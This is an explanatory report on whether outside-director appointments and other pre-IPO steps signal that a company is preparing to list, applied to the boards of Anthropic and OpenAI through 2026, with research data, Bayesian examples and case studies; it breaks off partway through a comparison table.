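# AI labs' boards and stock market listings: what outside directors and IPO timing say about readiness for public markets

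## What does going public involve, and why watch a company's board for signs of it?

Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually begin as private companies. Founders, employees and a limited group of investors own the shares, and the general public cannot buy them. In an initial public offering, or IPO, a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and the shares then trade on a stock exchange. Several labs have added experienced outsiders to their boards of directors while preparing for an IPO. How much we can learn from those appointments depends on what a board does, what steps lead to a listing, and how much of the process the public can see.

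In December 2026, three companies are at different stages of going public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX listed on the same exchange in June at $135 a share, according to Mawson's *Elon Musk raises his $75bn in world record listing* (2026). It had bought the AI lab xAI in February, and AI is now one of its three business segments, according to Metrotoday's *SpaceX sotto il prezzo dell’IPO* (2026), so investors who want a stake in xAI must also invest in SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. It sent regulators a draft filing in June, and the Financial Times reported on 1 December that it now aims to list in the first half of 2027, according to the German market survey *Die größten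 Börsengänge 2027* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors must by law balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. A PBC keeps that status when it lists, as The Paypers, a payments news site, noted when Anthropic filed.

### What a board does and who sits on it

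Anthropic and OpenAI, like most large US companies, are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* places a company's business and affairs under the direction of its board. In practice, executives run the company from day to day, and the board decides the largest matters. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, list these as hiring and firing executives, approving big budget items, and starting transactions such as a sale of the company, an issue of new shares or an IPO. Investors often have contractual rights to block a deal, but they want board seats because those rights don't let them start one.

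Three kinds of people sit on a private company's board. Executives, often the founders, work in the business. Investors' representatives usually come from the venture capital firms that financed it. Outside directors are neither executives nor investors' representatives. (Ewens and Malenko call them independent directors, but stock exchanges use that term for directors who meet the exchanges' own legal test.) Ewens and Malenko traced the boards of 7,780 venture-backed startups from 2002 to 2017, using regulatory filings, commercial databases and sorting by hand. The average board had 4.5 members: about two investors' representatives, 1.7 executives and 0.8 outside directors.

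No law requires a private company to have outside directors. Delaware law requires only one director, who must be a human being, so a founder can be the only director. Still, Ewens and Malenko found an outside director in about half of their yearly observations of startups. Their main explanation is that an outside director can break ties. After the second round of financing, the median startup's board has two executives, two investors' representatives and one outside director, who has the deciding vote if founders and investors disagree over whether to sell the company or replace its chief executive. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Startups were 19% more likely to have an outside director with the deciding vote when their first round included an investor with a record of replacing chief executives.

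The job of outside directors changes as a company grows. Those who join late have typically held several executive posts and served on the boards of listed companies, which Ewens and Malenko interpret as a shift from mediating to advising. Exchange rules also generally require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A private company may therefore appoint an outside director to mediate, to advise or to help meet those rules ahead of a listing, and it is seldom clear from the announcement which.

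### The steps to a US listing

Companies start preparing to go public years ahead. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Evolution of Corporate Governance* (2018) reports a survey of 53 founders and chief executives from 47 companies that listed in the US between 2010 and 2018. On average, these companies brought in the auditor they would use at the IPO four years beforehand, the finance chief and first outside director three years beforehand, and an in-house general counsel two years beforehand. The auditor comes early because the IPO filing must contain audited accounts for past years. About two thirds of the finance chiefs were responsible for overseeing the accounting systems in place at the IPO.

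Companies varied widely around those averages. About 40% added their first outside director more than three years before listing, but 44% did so in the year before the IPO or in the IPO year. The companies were also small by the standards of AI labs, with a median market value of $392 million at IPO. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic's offer price valued it at around $1.5 trillion. That is nearly four thousand times the median.

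Law firms then help to draft the filing. Many companies rely on them heavily, and 18% of those in the Stanford survey hired no in-house general counsel until after the IPO. Investment banks act as underwriters, organising the sale and placing the shares with investors. Anthropic's filing announcement named Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as the contacts for its prospectus, the document that describes the offering to buyers.

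The formal process begins when the company sends the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, a draft of its registration statement, known as Form S-1. SEC staff send comments and the company revises the draft. If the company submits the draft confidentially, the public does not see this exchange. A confidential submission does not commit the company to going public. Anthropic (2026) announced its submission on 1 June and said it gave the company "the option to go public". OpenAI published a notice of a few lines, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), a week later. It said it was announcing the submission because it expected the news to leak, and that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

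A company that decides to go ahead must publicly file its registration statement and earlier drafts at least 15 days before the roadshow, when executives and bankers present the company to large investors, according to the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*. The public S-1 contains the financial statements and business disclosures that SEC regulations prescribe, plus anything else needed to keep those disclosures from misleading readers. According to PwC's *Going public?* (2025), a guide for companies preparing to list, the S-1 must also identify which directors are independent and give each director's occupation, recent experience and other listed-company boards over the past five years. The accounting firm MGO says the letters between SEC staff and the company come out no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which is after investors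 have bought shares.

During the roadshow, the banks learn how many shares investors want and at what price. Anthropic's updated prospectus gave a range of $70 to $78 a share. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that demand was strong enough for the company to set the price at $83 on 18 November. Nobody may sell the shares until the registration statement takes effect. Once it did, Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion was due to the company. The shares first traded on the exchange on 19 November, at $111.50. The 34% gain went to investors who had bought at the offer price, not to Anthropic.

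Outsiders can see some of these steps more easily than others. Companies usually announce a new finance chief or director. They rarely announce a new auditor or law firm, and news of the banks tends to reach the press through leaks. The draft S-1 stays hidden unless the company chooses to mention it, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did. Nearly everything after the public S-1 happens in the open, but that stage can be short because the SEC requires only 15 days between the public filing and the roadshow. A board appointment may come years earlier, so boards are worth watching if appointments are evidence that a company is preparing to go public.

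### Why an appointment might count as a signal

In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence worked out when an action can inform people about something they cannot observe. Suppose two dealers sell used cars that look alike. One knows its cars are sound and expects a year of repairs to cost $200 per car, while the other expects $2,000. Buyers will pay $1,000 extra for a car with a one-year warranty. Offering one would earn the first dealer $800 per car and lose the second $1,000, so only the first offers it, and buyers can infer that its cars are better. The signal works only if the extra payment is more than the warranty costs the dealer with sound cars and less than it costs the other. If warranties were cheap for both dealers, both would offer them and buyers would learn nothing.

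Outsiders may want to know whether a private lab's affairs are in order and whether it plans to list, but they can't observe either directly. A board appointment is arguably a signal of the first, in Spence's sense. PwC tells companies to expect that candidates will investigate the business, its executives and the other directors before they accept, and will ask about the insurance that covers directors against lawsuits. Sought-after candidates can also join only a few boards. Directors of listed companies reported spending an average of 242 hours on board work in 2024, and Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, recommends voting against anyone who sits on more than five listed boards. A person with a reputation to protect has good reason to turn down a company with doubtful accounts, so that company would have to pay more to get the same person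 or do without them.

The appointment looks weaker as a signal that a company plans to list. A company with no such plan can seat the same person at much the same cost, and may want to, for advice or to break ties. The main difference is that a company close to an IPO benefits more, because it will soon need directors who satisfy exchange rules. In the Stanford survey, 83% of companies said they became serious about governance as part of a plan to go public, but the survey covered only companies that did go public. It doesn't show how many others recruited similar directors and stayed private, and without that number nobody can work out the odds that a given appointment leads to a listing. The appointment isn't a necessary step either, since 10% of the surveyed companies added no outside directors before their IPO.

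PwC, which sells advice on IPOs, argues that having a board in working order by the time of listing "can send an important message to potential investors". But only 12% of the founders and chief executives in the Stanford survey believed that the quality of their governance affected their share price, and in interviews most described good governance as something that investors and the SEC simply require. If they are right, a company needs a respectable board to go public, but having one does little to distinguish it from other listed companies.

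The listing itself may be the stronger signal. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a "credentializing moment of being a public company", when outsiders check the balance sheet and the SEC supervises the business. This scrutiny would hurt a company with unsound accounts far more than one with sound accounts. But a balance sheet doesn't show whether a lab would hold back a profitable model that it considered dangerous.

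### Two kinds of governance readiness

Calling a lab "ready" for public markets can mean two things. One is that the lab can meet the rules for public companies, which require audited accounts on schedule, working financial controls, and a board with certain committees. The other is that it can keep its stated mission once outside shareholders own its stock. The second meaning matters most for a lab with a safety-focused charter, meaning founding documents that bind it to a public purpose, such as developing AI safely, alongside profit.

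Two imaginary labs show that a company can be ready to list without having a board that can resist investor pressure, and vice versa. The first has clean accounts, an experienced audit committee and a single class of ordinary shares, and it has promised to delay any model that fails its safety tests. A model fails, the board delays it, and the share price drops. Under Delaware's default rule, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove the entire board without cause. They do, and the new directors release the model. Under the second lab's charter, the holders of a special class of shares, who have no financial stake in the company, elect most of the directors. Delaware law then allows only those holders to remove those directors without cause, so the board can resist investor pressure. But the lab's accounts run months late and none of its directors could chair an audit committee,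 so it is not ready to list.

Experienced outside directors mostly help a company prepare to meet the rules for public companies, because they know how an audit committee works and what the SEC expects. Whether they can protect the company's mission can't be judged from their experience alone, because it depends on who elects them and who can remove them.

Executives' statements do not settle it either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a message on the day the company listed, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in an early December memo to accept the pressures that come with a disciplined business and resist those that get in the way of the mission, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. The memo also made revenue the company's most important business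 metric. Both men may well mean what they wrote. But a lab that would give way under pressure could publish the same sentences almost as easily, at least until somebody held it to them, so the statements are weak evidence by Spence's test.

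## Does adding an experienced outside director predict a listing?

Listings are so rare that most companies that add an outside director never go public, even though most companies that list on a US exchange add one first. Studies of companies that have already listed can't show how likely a private company is to go public after it recruits, say, a retired bank chief. The few studies with wider samples suggest that having an outside director roughly doubles the odds of a listing, but that the appointment is a poor guide to the date.

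### How companies that went public built their boards

Only 16% of companies in the Stanford Graduate School of Business survey appointed their first outside director two or three years before the IPO, so the three-year average doesn't describe a typical company. The rest appointed one either earlier or within about a year of the IPO. Some companies probably wanted an outsider's advice while they were young, and others waited until a listing was close.

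By the IPO, the average company had added three outside directors. The survey asked founders and chief executives which skills had led them to choose the first one. They cited industry experience in 55% of answers, experience of governance, boards or regulation in 18%, and experience of growing companies or taking them public in only 8%. One interviewee described a more deliberate change, in which half of the venture capitalists left the board about six months before the IPO and "true, seasoned, public company board members" took their seats.

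*Puttin' on the ritz* (Chen, Hambrick and Pollock, 2008) studied 242 software companies in the final year before their IPOs. It tested two explanations for why companies hired prestigious executives and directors in that year. In the "snowball" model, companies that already have well-known people find it easy to attract more. In the "dressing-up" model, companies without such people hurry to recruit some before the IPO. Snowballing explained much of the hiring, but there was also strong evidence of dressing up. As the IPO approached, companies short of prestige hired aggressively and paid more for the people they got.

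According to *Investor relations and IPO performance* (2020), less visible companies with inexperienced managers also tend to prepare by hiring investor relations consultants before the IPO. So several impressive appointments in a short time may be a stronger sign of a coming listing when the company is obscure. A frontier AI lab is closer to the snowball case, because eminent people will join it at almost any time. Their arrival is therefore weaker evidence that a listing is near.

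The software study has the same flaw as the Stanford survey, since it includes only companies that went public. Even if nearly all of those companies appointed an experienced outside director first, most companies that make such an appointment may never list.

### Turning the question round

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Here it needs three numbers: the chance of a listing before the news of an appointment (the prior), how often companies make such an appointment in the year before they list, and how often they make one in other years. The revised chance is:

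(prior × rate before a listing) ÷ [(prior × rate before a listing) + ((1 − prior) × rate in other years)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies appoint an experienced outside director in 60% of the years before a listing and in 30% of other years. Suppose also that 20 of 100 private companies will list within a year. Twelve of those 20 make an appointment, as do 24 of the other 80, so 12 of the 36 companies that make an appointment go on to list. Seeing an appointment therefore raises the estimated chance of a listing from 20% to 33%, which is still less likely than not.

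Now suppose that 70 of the 100 companies will list, perhaps because all 100 have said they want to. Forty-two of the 70 make an appointment, as do 9 of the other 30, so learning of an appointment raises the chance of a listing from 70% to 82%. The appointment is equally strong evidence in both cases because it doubles the odds, but the final chances differ because the observer knew different things beforehand. So when a company with known IPO plans appoints a famous director, much of people's confidence that it will list comes from the plans.

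The rate of such appointments in other years matters just as much. With the same 20% prior and 60% rate before a listing, an appointment raises the chance of a listing only to 21% if companies make such appointments in 55% of other years. If they make them in only 5% of other years, the chance rises to 75%. Neither the Stanford survey nor the software study measured the rate in other years.

### What became of companies that appointed outsiders

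Ewens and Malenko come closer to an answer, because most of the 7,780 startups in their data never listed. By the third quarter of 2019, 3.6% had gone public and other companies had bought 32.8%. Ewens and Malenko tracked both groups' boards for up to eight years before the IPO or sale. The groups had similar numbers of outside directors in the early years, but as the IPO or sale approached, 35% of the startups that went public added one, compared with 15% of those that were bought.

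About 280 startups in the sample listed and about 2,550 sold themselves, so about 10% of exits were IPOs. If 35% of the first group and 15% of the second added an outside director shortly before exiting, that makes about 98 startups that listed and 383 that were sold. By this rough calculation, about 20% of the exits that followed such an appointment were IPOs, twice the overall rate, and the other 80% were sales. The calculation leaves out the majority of startups, which had neither listed nor found a buyer, and Ewens and Malenko don't give a comparable rate of appointments for them.

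A director's own experience helps somewhat in predicting a listing. Ewens and Malenko found that outside directors who had served on a listed company's board were 9.5 percentage points more likely than others to join late, meaning at least five years after the startup's first venture funding. Only 12% of all outside directors joined that late, so roughly a fifth of those with listed-company experience did, and the other four fifths joined earlier, when an IPO was probably still far off. Even those who joined late may not have joined near an IPO, because "late" refers only to the startup's age. Still, only 8.6% of the outside directors in the sample had ever sat on a listed company's board, so recruiting such a person is unusual for a startup and may be informative.

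Venugopal and Yerramilli (2024), in *Non-Executive Directors at Early-Stage Startups*, tracked startups from the appointment onward. Their sample has 30,205 startups founded between 2005 and 2015 that had reached Series A, the funding round in which a startup with a product tries to build a viable business. About a third of them (10,185) appointed a non-executive director at that stage. The term covers both investors' representatives and outside directors, but outside directors were the larger group. Only 967 startups in the sample went public, so even if all of them had appointed a non-executive director at Series A, fewer than 10% of the startups that made such an appointment would have listed.

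Startups that appoint directors early may be better startups to begin with, so Venugopal and Yerramilli tried to isolate the effect of the appointment. They counted the people in each startup's city who had recently been directors or senior executives. A startup with many such people nearby is more likely to appoint one, for reasons that may be unrelated to its prospects. They estimate that an early non-executive director raises the chance of an exit by 6.8 percentage points. Among startups that do exit, it raises the chance that the exit is an IPO by 16.4 points, a large effect given that only 19% of exits were IPOs. The method works only if a bigger local supply of executives doesn't help startups in any other way. That is doubtful, because the same executives could also join the startup as employees.

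Appointing an outside director can help predict a listing without causing it, as long as appointments tend to come before listings. But startups that exited did so an average of 7.2 years after Series A, so an early appointment is almost no help in predicting a listing within the next year or two. Among startups with an early non-executive director, those that chose outsiders over investors were 13.9 percentage points less likely to exit at all, but those that did exit were 11.9 points more likely to do so through an IPO. The first difference makes a listing less likely and the second makes it more likely, so an early outside director is not clearly a sign of an eventual listing.

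Boards just before the exit are more informative. Venugopal and Yerramilli report an outside director on 55% of boards before an IPO, 25% before a sale, and 35% among all startups that had reached a late funding stage (Series D or beyond). By their counts, 35% of the 1,508 startups with an outside director just before an exit went public, compared with 13% of the 3,456 without one.

The comparison with all late-stage startups is the most useful for somebody watching a large private company, because it includes startups that stayed private. An outside director was about 1.6 times as common on boards before an IPO as on late-stage boards in general. A prior estimate of a 20% chance of listing would therefore rise to about 32%, close to the result of the invented example.

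There are two reasons to treat even this modest figure with care. First, the data come mainly from Crunchbase, a crowd-sourced database, and Venugopal and Yerramilli acknowledge that it probably misses unannounced appointments. That may be why they find outside directors on only 55% of boards before an IPO, while 90% of the companies in the Stanford survey had added at least one. Second, the pattern is much the same for angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. They or their representatives sat on 51% of boards before an IPO and 23% before a sale, nearly the same ratio as for outside directors. An outside director may mostly be a sign that a company has grown large enough to have a full board. Consistent with this, Thakwani found in a student thesis that tracked 2,704 venture-backed Indian companies year by year that those with larger boards were more likely to exit,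 though the thesis counts IPOs and sales together.

Companies' own intentions are consistent with this. In *The First Outside Director*, Larcker and Tayan (2020) surveyed 47 companies, a different group from the one in the Stanford survey, about why they had recruited their first outside director. Of the 60% that were still private, 36% intended to go public, 28% did not, and 36% were undecided. Those are only about ten, eight and ten companies, so the percentages are unreliable. Still, all of these companies had appointed an outside director, and only about a third intended to go public.

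### Other reasons to recruit an eminent outsider

Companies most often add their first outside director for advice. In Larcker and Tayan's survey, 71% of companies cited industry expertise as a reason for their choice, while only 7% recruited the director for governance experience. The founder usually found the candidate, and a third of companies considered nobody else. Only 24% of the directors had no earlier connection to the company. Companies said that these directors helped most with strategy and with mentoring managers. Other contributions included preparing for an IPO, finding customers, building accounting systems and dealing with legal and regulatory matters.

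Directors also help startups recruit executives. Venugopal and Yerramilli compared actual executive hires at startups with similar pairings that never happened. An outside chief executive with a past connection to one of the startup's early non-executive directors was 7.5 percentage points more likely to join, against an average of 11% in the comparison. Connections to the founders made no measurable difference. A company that needs a professional chief executive therefore has a reason to recruit a well-connected director, whether or not it plans to list.

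Companies also add outside directors to resolve disputes between founders and investors, which complicates the link with listings because the dispute may be about the IPO itself. Ewens and Malenko draw on a theory by the legal scholar Brian Broughman. In his theory, venture capitalists want to list too early so that they can cash out and raise their next fund, while founders want to list too late because they dislike the pressures of public markets. An outside director with the deciding vote steers the board to a date in between. Adding one might therefore speed up a listing if founders had controlled the company and delay it if investors had.

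Uber shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell these motives apart. Its founder, Travis Kalanick, lost the chief executive's job in the summer of 2017 after a series of scandals. That September, he named former heads of Xerox and Merrill Lynch to the board. The immediate cause was a fight with investors, and the directors were about to vote on changes that would reduce his power, but the appointments could easily have looked like IPO preparation. Uber did not go public until May 2019.

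A company may also want a director whom regulators trust. Mark Carney, who had run the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England, joined the board of the payments company Stripe in 2021. Payments companies answer to financial regulators in every country where they operate, so a former central banker is useful to them whether or not they plan an IPO. Stripe did not list in the years that followed. During one of the worst IPO markets in more than a decade, The Information reported that Stripe had told employees it planned to either go public or let them sell shares within the next year. Its columnist guessed that Stripe would let them sell.

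Stripe has repeatedly used tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from employees. This removes one of the main pressures to list. A tender offer in February 2025 valued Stripe at $91 billion. Confino (2025), in *Stripe hits a $91 billion valuation amid 'lumpy' payments growth*, reported a co-founder's view that lumpy growth can't be managed to tight quarterly earnings targets. Another tender offer followed a year later at $159 billion, which Axios (2026) took as a further sign that the company was in no rush to go public. Stripe's president, John Collison, told CNBC that month that it had no immediate plans to do so, according to This Week in Fintech. Carney's appointment five years earlier had not been followed by an IPO.

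The same inference fails more badly for Theranos, a blood-testing startup whose board included two former US secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and a former secretary of defense. The company never listed. Its technology did not work as advertised, it closed in 2018, and a jury later convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. The scrutiny that reputable candidates are expected to give a company before joining its board failed here. Most of the famous directors had made their careers in government and the military and were poorly placed to judge a blood test.

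These cases show that the number of eminent directors who join companies that stay private isn't negligible. They don't show how often it happens, since people remember Stripe and Theranos because they are striking. They also show that a company's circumstances often explain an appointment. For example, trouble with regulators is enough to explain why a company would appoint a former regulator. Without an IPO, it is harder to explain why a retired finance chief would join a company with no debts, no scandal and a full set of advisers.

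### Which other signs are stronger

A step is a strong sign of a coming IPO if companies that aren't going public rarely take it. No study in this literature measures this for the full range of pre-IPO steps, so any ranking of them relies partly on judgment. The Stanford survey does give the timing of three steps at companies that listed.

| Step | More than 3 years before IPO | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year | IPO year |
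|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outside director | 40% | 8% | 8% | 27% | 17% |
| Finance chief at the IPO | 28% | 13% | 13% | 38% | 8% |
| Auditor at the IPO | 47% | 8% | 8% | 35% | 2% |

None of the three steps reliably predicts when a company will list. Companies took each step in the IPO year or the year before in 37% to 46% of cases. Hiring a finance chief is a slightly better signal than the other two, and the person's background adds some information. Of the finance chiefs who took these companies public, 58% had already held the same job at a listed company. A private company may want such a person to manage its growth, but experience of reporting to shareholders and the SEC is most useful to a company that expects to list.

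Confidential submission of a draft S-1 is the strongest sign that a company will list. Preparing the draft takes audited accounts and a great deal of legal work, and its only use is to make a listing possible. Submission doesn't settle the date, as the different paths of Anthropic and OpenAI since June show. Because companies can keep their drafts secret, it is hard to count those that never led to a listing.

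**Hiring banks to underwrite an IPO** comes next, for much the same reason. But large private companies also use banks for loans and private share sales, so a leaked report that a company is "talking to banks" may refer only to those.

**Directors' pay** could be nearly as informative, if outsiders could see it. *Director Compensation* (Dunshee, 2026) summarises research by the pay consultancy Semler Brossy on 20 well-known technology companies before their IPOs. More than half of the share grants to outside directors were conditional on an IPO, and only two of the companies paid directors any cash. A director on such terms will earn little or nothing unless the company lists, and so is unlikely to accept them without some assurance that it plans to.

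The form of directors' pay also changes as the IPO approaches. Three years or more before the IPO, a typical grant is 0.2% to 0.5% of the company, spread over four years. Between 36 and 18 months before, it is more often a fixed dollar amount, commonly $300,000 to $750,000 up front. In the last 18 months, directors receive around $250,000 to $350,000 a year in cash and shares, similar to pay at a listed company. But private companies seldom publish these terms, and the sample again includes only companies on their way to an IPO.

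**A change in the whole board** is the best sign of a coming listing that outsiders can usually see without a leak. When several investors' representatives leave within a few months and people with listed-company experience replace them, as in the Stanford interviewee's account, the need for advice or a tie-breaking vote doesn't explain the change well. Adding someone qualified to chair the audit committee, which oversees the company's accounts and its auditor, also hints at a listing, because a listed company must have such a committee. Alone, it is weaker evidence, since a big private company with lenders and outside investors has other reasons to want its accounts in order.

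Adding one experienced outside director is a weaker sign of a coming listing than hiring a finance chief with listed-company experience, and much weaker than filing for an IPO or hiring banks to run it. A new auditor or general counsel is an even weaker sign. Three quarters of the companies in the Stanford survey had a Big Four auditor at their IPO, but those that switched to one often did so because they had outgrown a regional firm. Some companies list without an in-house general counsel, so not having one doesn't rule out a listing.

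Treating these signs as independent can overstate the chance of a listing. Take the invented 20% prior again, and suppose that a new finance chief and a new outside director each double the odds of a listing. If the two signs were independent, seeing both would raise the chance to 50%. But a growing company tends to hire both, whether or not it wants to go public. If the second appointment always follows from the first, it adds no information, and the chance stays at 33%, where the first appointment put it. For a fast-growing company that fills both posts within a few months, the right figure is probably nearer to 33% than to 50%.

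## What did AI developers' boards look like before they listed or chose not to?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each added experienced outsiders to their boards every year since 2024, when neither was known to be preparing an IPO. By the time reporters began to link the appointments to a listing, newspapers had already reported that Anthropic had lawyers working on an IPO, and OpenAI had announced its draft S-1. People therefore learned little new from the appointments about whether these labs would list, and even less about when.

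### Anthropic's directors, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024 Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sat on the company's small board with Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. That May, Muehlhauser stepped down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and Jay Kreps joined. Plushcap (2024), which indexes company blogs, dates the announcement to 29 May.

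Kreps was co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data infrastructure company that had listed on Nasdaq in 2021. Anthropic said his experience of building technology companies would matter as it prepared for "the next phase of growth", and that he would help with products for business customers. It didn't mention the listing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, chose him. Anthropic had designed the trust to pick a growing share of the company's directors over time. When he joined, a director from the AI safety field left the board.

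A year later, on 28 May 2025, the trust appointed Reed Hastings, who had co-founded Netflix, run it for 25 years and served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. According to Anthropic, the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025) covered the gift, the trust and Anthropic's $61.5 billion valuation, but not the possibility of an IPO.

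Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026. He had been finance chief of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. In Anthropic (2026), Daniela Amodei praised his record of helping organisations in technology, public service and governance. The first sentence of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) mentioned his "key role" in taking General Motors public. Both are plausible reasons for appointing him. A company close to an IPO needs someone who has been through one, and a lab that sells to the government and argues with it over regulation has an obvious use for a former Trump official.

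Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Anthropic's board next, in April. Anthropic said that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in one of the most heavily regulated industries, and that he shared its belief in AI's potential for healthcare. Swissinfo's *Novartis CEO joins Anthropic’s board of directors* reports that The Wall Street Journal linked his appointment to both a possible IPO and Anthropic's healthcare plans. The link to healthcare is plausible, since Anthropic bought a biotech startup, Coefficient Bio, for $400 million the same month. Business Today's *Why Vas Narasimhan’s entry to Anthropic’s board matters ahead of IPO* cited him and Liddell as evidence that Anthropic was building a board for public markets.

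Anthropic didn't say who had appointed Liddell, but the board's makeup implies that the trust did. When Narasimhan joined, the company said that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the seven-member board, which means at least four. The two Amodeis are executives and Razavi comes from an investor, which leaves Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Swissinfo also reports that the trust chose Liddell. All four experienced outsiders therefore got their seats from the trust, which exists to protect the company's mission, rather than from shareholders preparing to sell. The trust may still have had a listing in mind, since it needed directors whom public investors would accept.

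Kreps may not have stayed until the listing. In October 2026, UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, relaying Fortune, described a board of seven. In November, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* named six directors and left him out. The shorter list could reflect a vacancy or a mistake. If it was a vacancy, the trust's appointees held three of the six filled seats until the trust chose a successor.

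According to Financial Express, a firm owned by Narasimhan and his wife also paid just under $10 million for preferred shares in Anthropic's Series H funding round. These correspond to 169,770 ordinary shares, worth about $14 million at the IPO price. Many investors wanted shares in that round, so the chance to buy them was closer to a perk than a sacrifice. That weakens the purchase as a signal about the business, although in principle a director who invests his own money sends a stronger signal than one who only takes a seat, because he loses money if he is wrong. The public also learned of the purchase only from the prospectus. Directors chosen by the trustees may own Anthropic shares, although the trustees are not allowed to.

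### OpenAI's directors after November 2023

OpenAI rebuilt its board because of a crisis. In November 2023 a six-member nonprofit board controlled the company. Its members were Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president), Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist) and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board.

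They had the legal power to do this, but investors pressed for Altman's return. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, having been offered jobs by Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

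In March 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that three new directors were joining its board and Altman was returning, which it called a first step towards expanding the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and sat on the board of the drug company Pfizer. Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, was a director of three listed companies. Fidji Simo ran the grocery delivery company Instacart, which had gone public six months earlier, and was a director of Shopify. OpenAI said the three had led global organisations and dealt with complex regulation.

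All three of the new outside directors had served on a listed company's board, which is rare at startups and usually taken as a sign that a company is about to list. But OpenAI did not send the SEC a draft S-1 for another 27 months. The boardroom crisis is enough to explain the appointments, much as the fight with investors was at Uber.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, when the company was under pressure to show that it could protect its models from theft. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August for his expertise in AI safety. OpenAI said he would also sit on the board's Safety and Security Committee.

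Adebayo Ogunlesi joined OpenAI's board on 14 January 2025. He had spent 23 years at the bank Credit Suisse, including two running its investment banking worldwide, and had been lead director of Goldman Sachs. He knew a great deal about selling shares, but OpenAI (2025) wanted him mainly for his experience with infrastructure. He had founded Global Infrastructure Partners, a large infrastructure investor, and the announcement put most weight on building and financing AI infrastructure. A week later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

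David Vélez and Robin Vince joined OpenAI's board on 21 July 2026. Vélez founded Nubank, Latin America's largest digital bank, and took its parent company public in New York in 2021. Vince runs BNY, a listed bank, and was previously treasurer and chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company, cited their experience with technology, disciplined governance and philanthropy, but didn't mention an IPO or the audit committee. The Wall Street Journal reported that Vince would chair that committee, according to Asianet Newsable and the Brazilian business site NeoFeed.

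Most press coverage treated the two appointments as preparation for a listing. Quartz (2026) linked them to a potential IPO in its first sentence, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) called them the clearest governance signal so far that OpenAI would list. Asianet Newsable also described them as part of the long effort to strengthen the company's governance after Altman's dismissal. OpenAI also had reason to recruit because its board had lost two outside directors. Summers had resigned in November 2025 after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Simo had become an OpenAI executive.

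In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he votes only on the nonprofit's board and attends the for-profit's as a non-voting observer, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join both boards. Axios treated this as a safety appointment, and the foundation said he had been an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had made its confidential IPO submission three months earlier, so a lab may recruit a director for reasons other than the listing even while preparing for it.

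OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust. The nonprofit's board chooses its own new directors, and the nonprofit appoints the directors of the for-profit company.

### How the appointments line up with the IPO steps

The table compares each appointment with the date the lab confidentially submitted its draft S-1. Anthropic did so on 1 June 2026 and filed publicly on 26 October. OpenAI announced its submission a week after Anthropic's.

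| Director | Joined | Timing relative to the draft S-1 | Firmest IPO step reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Kreps | May 2024 | 24 months before | None |
| Hastings | May 2025 | 12 months before | None |
| Liddell | February 2026 | 3½ months before | Law firm at work, informal bank talks |
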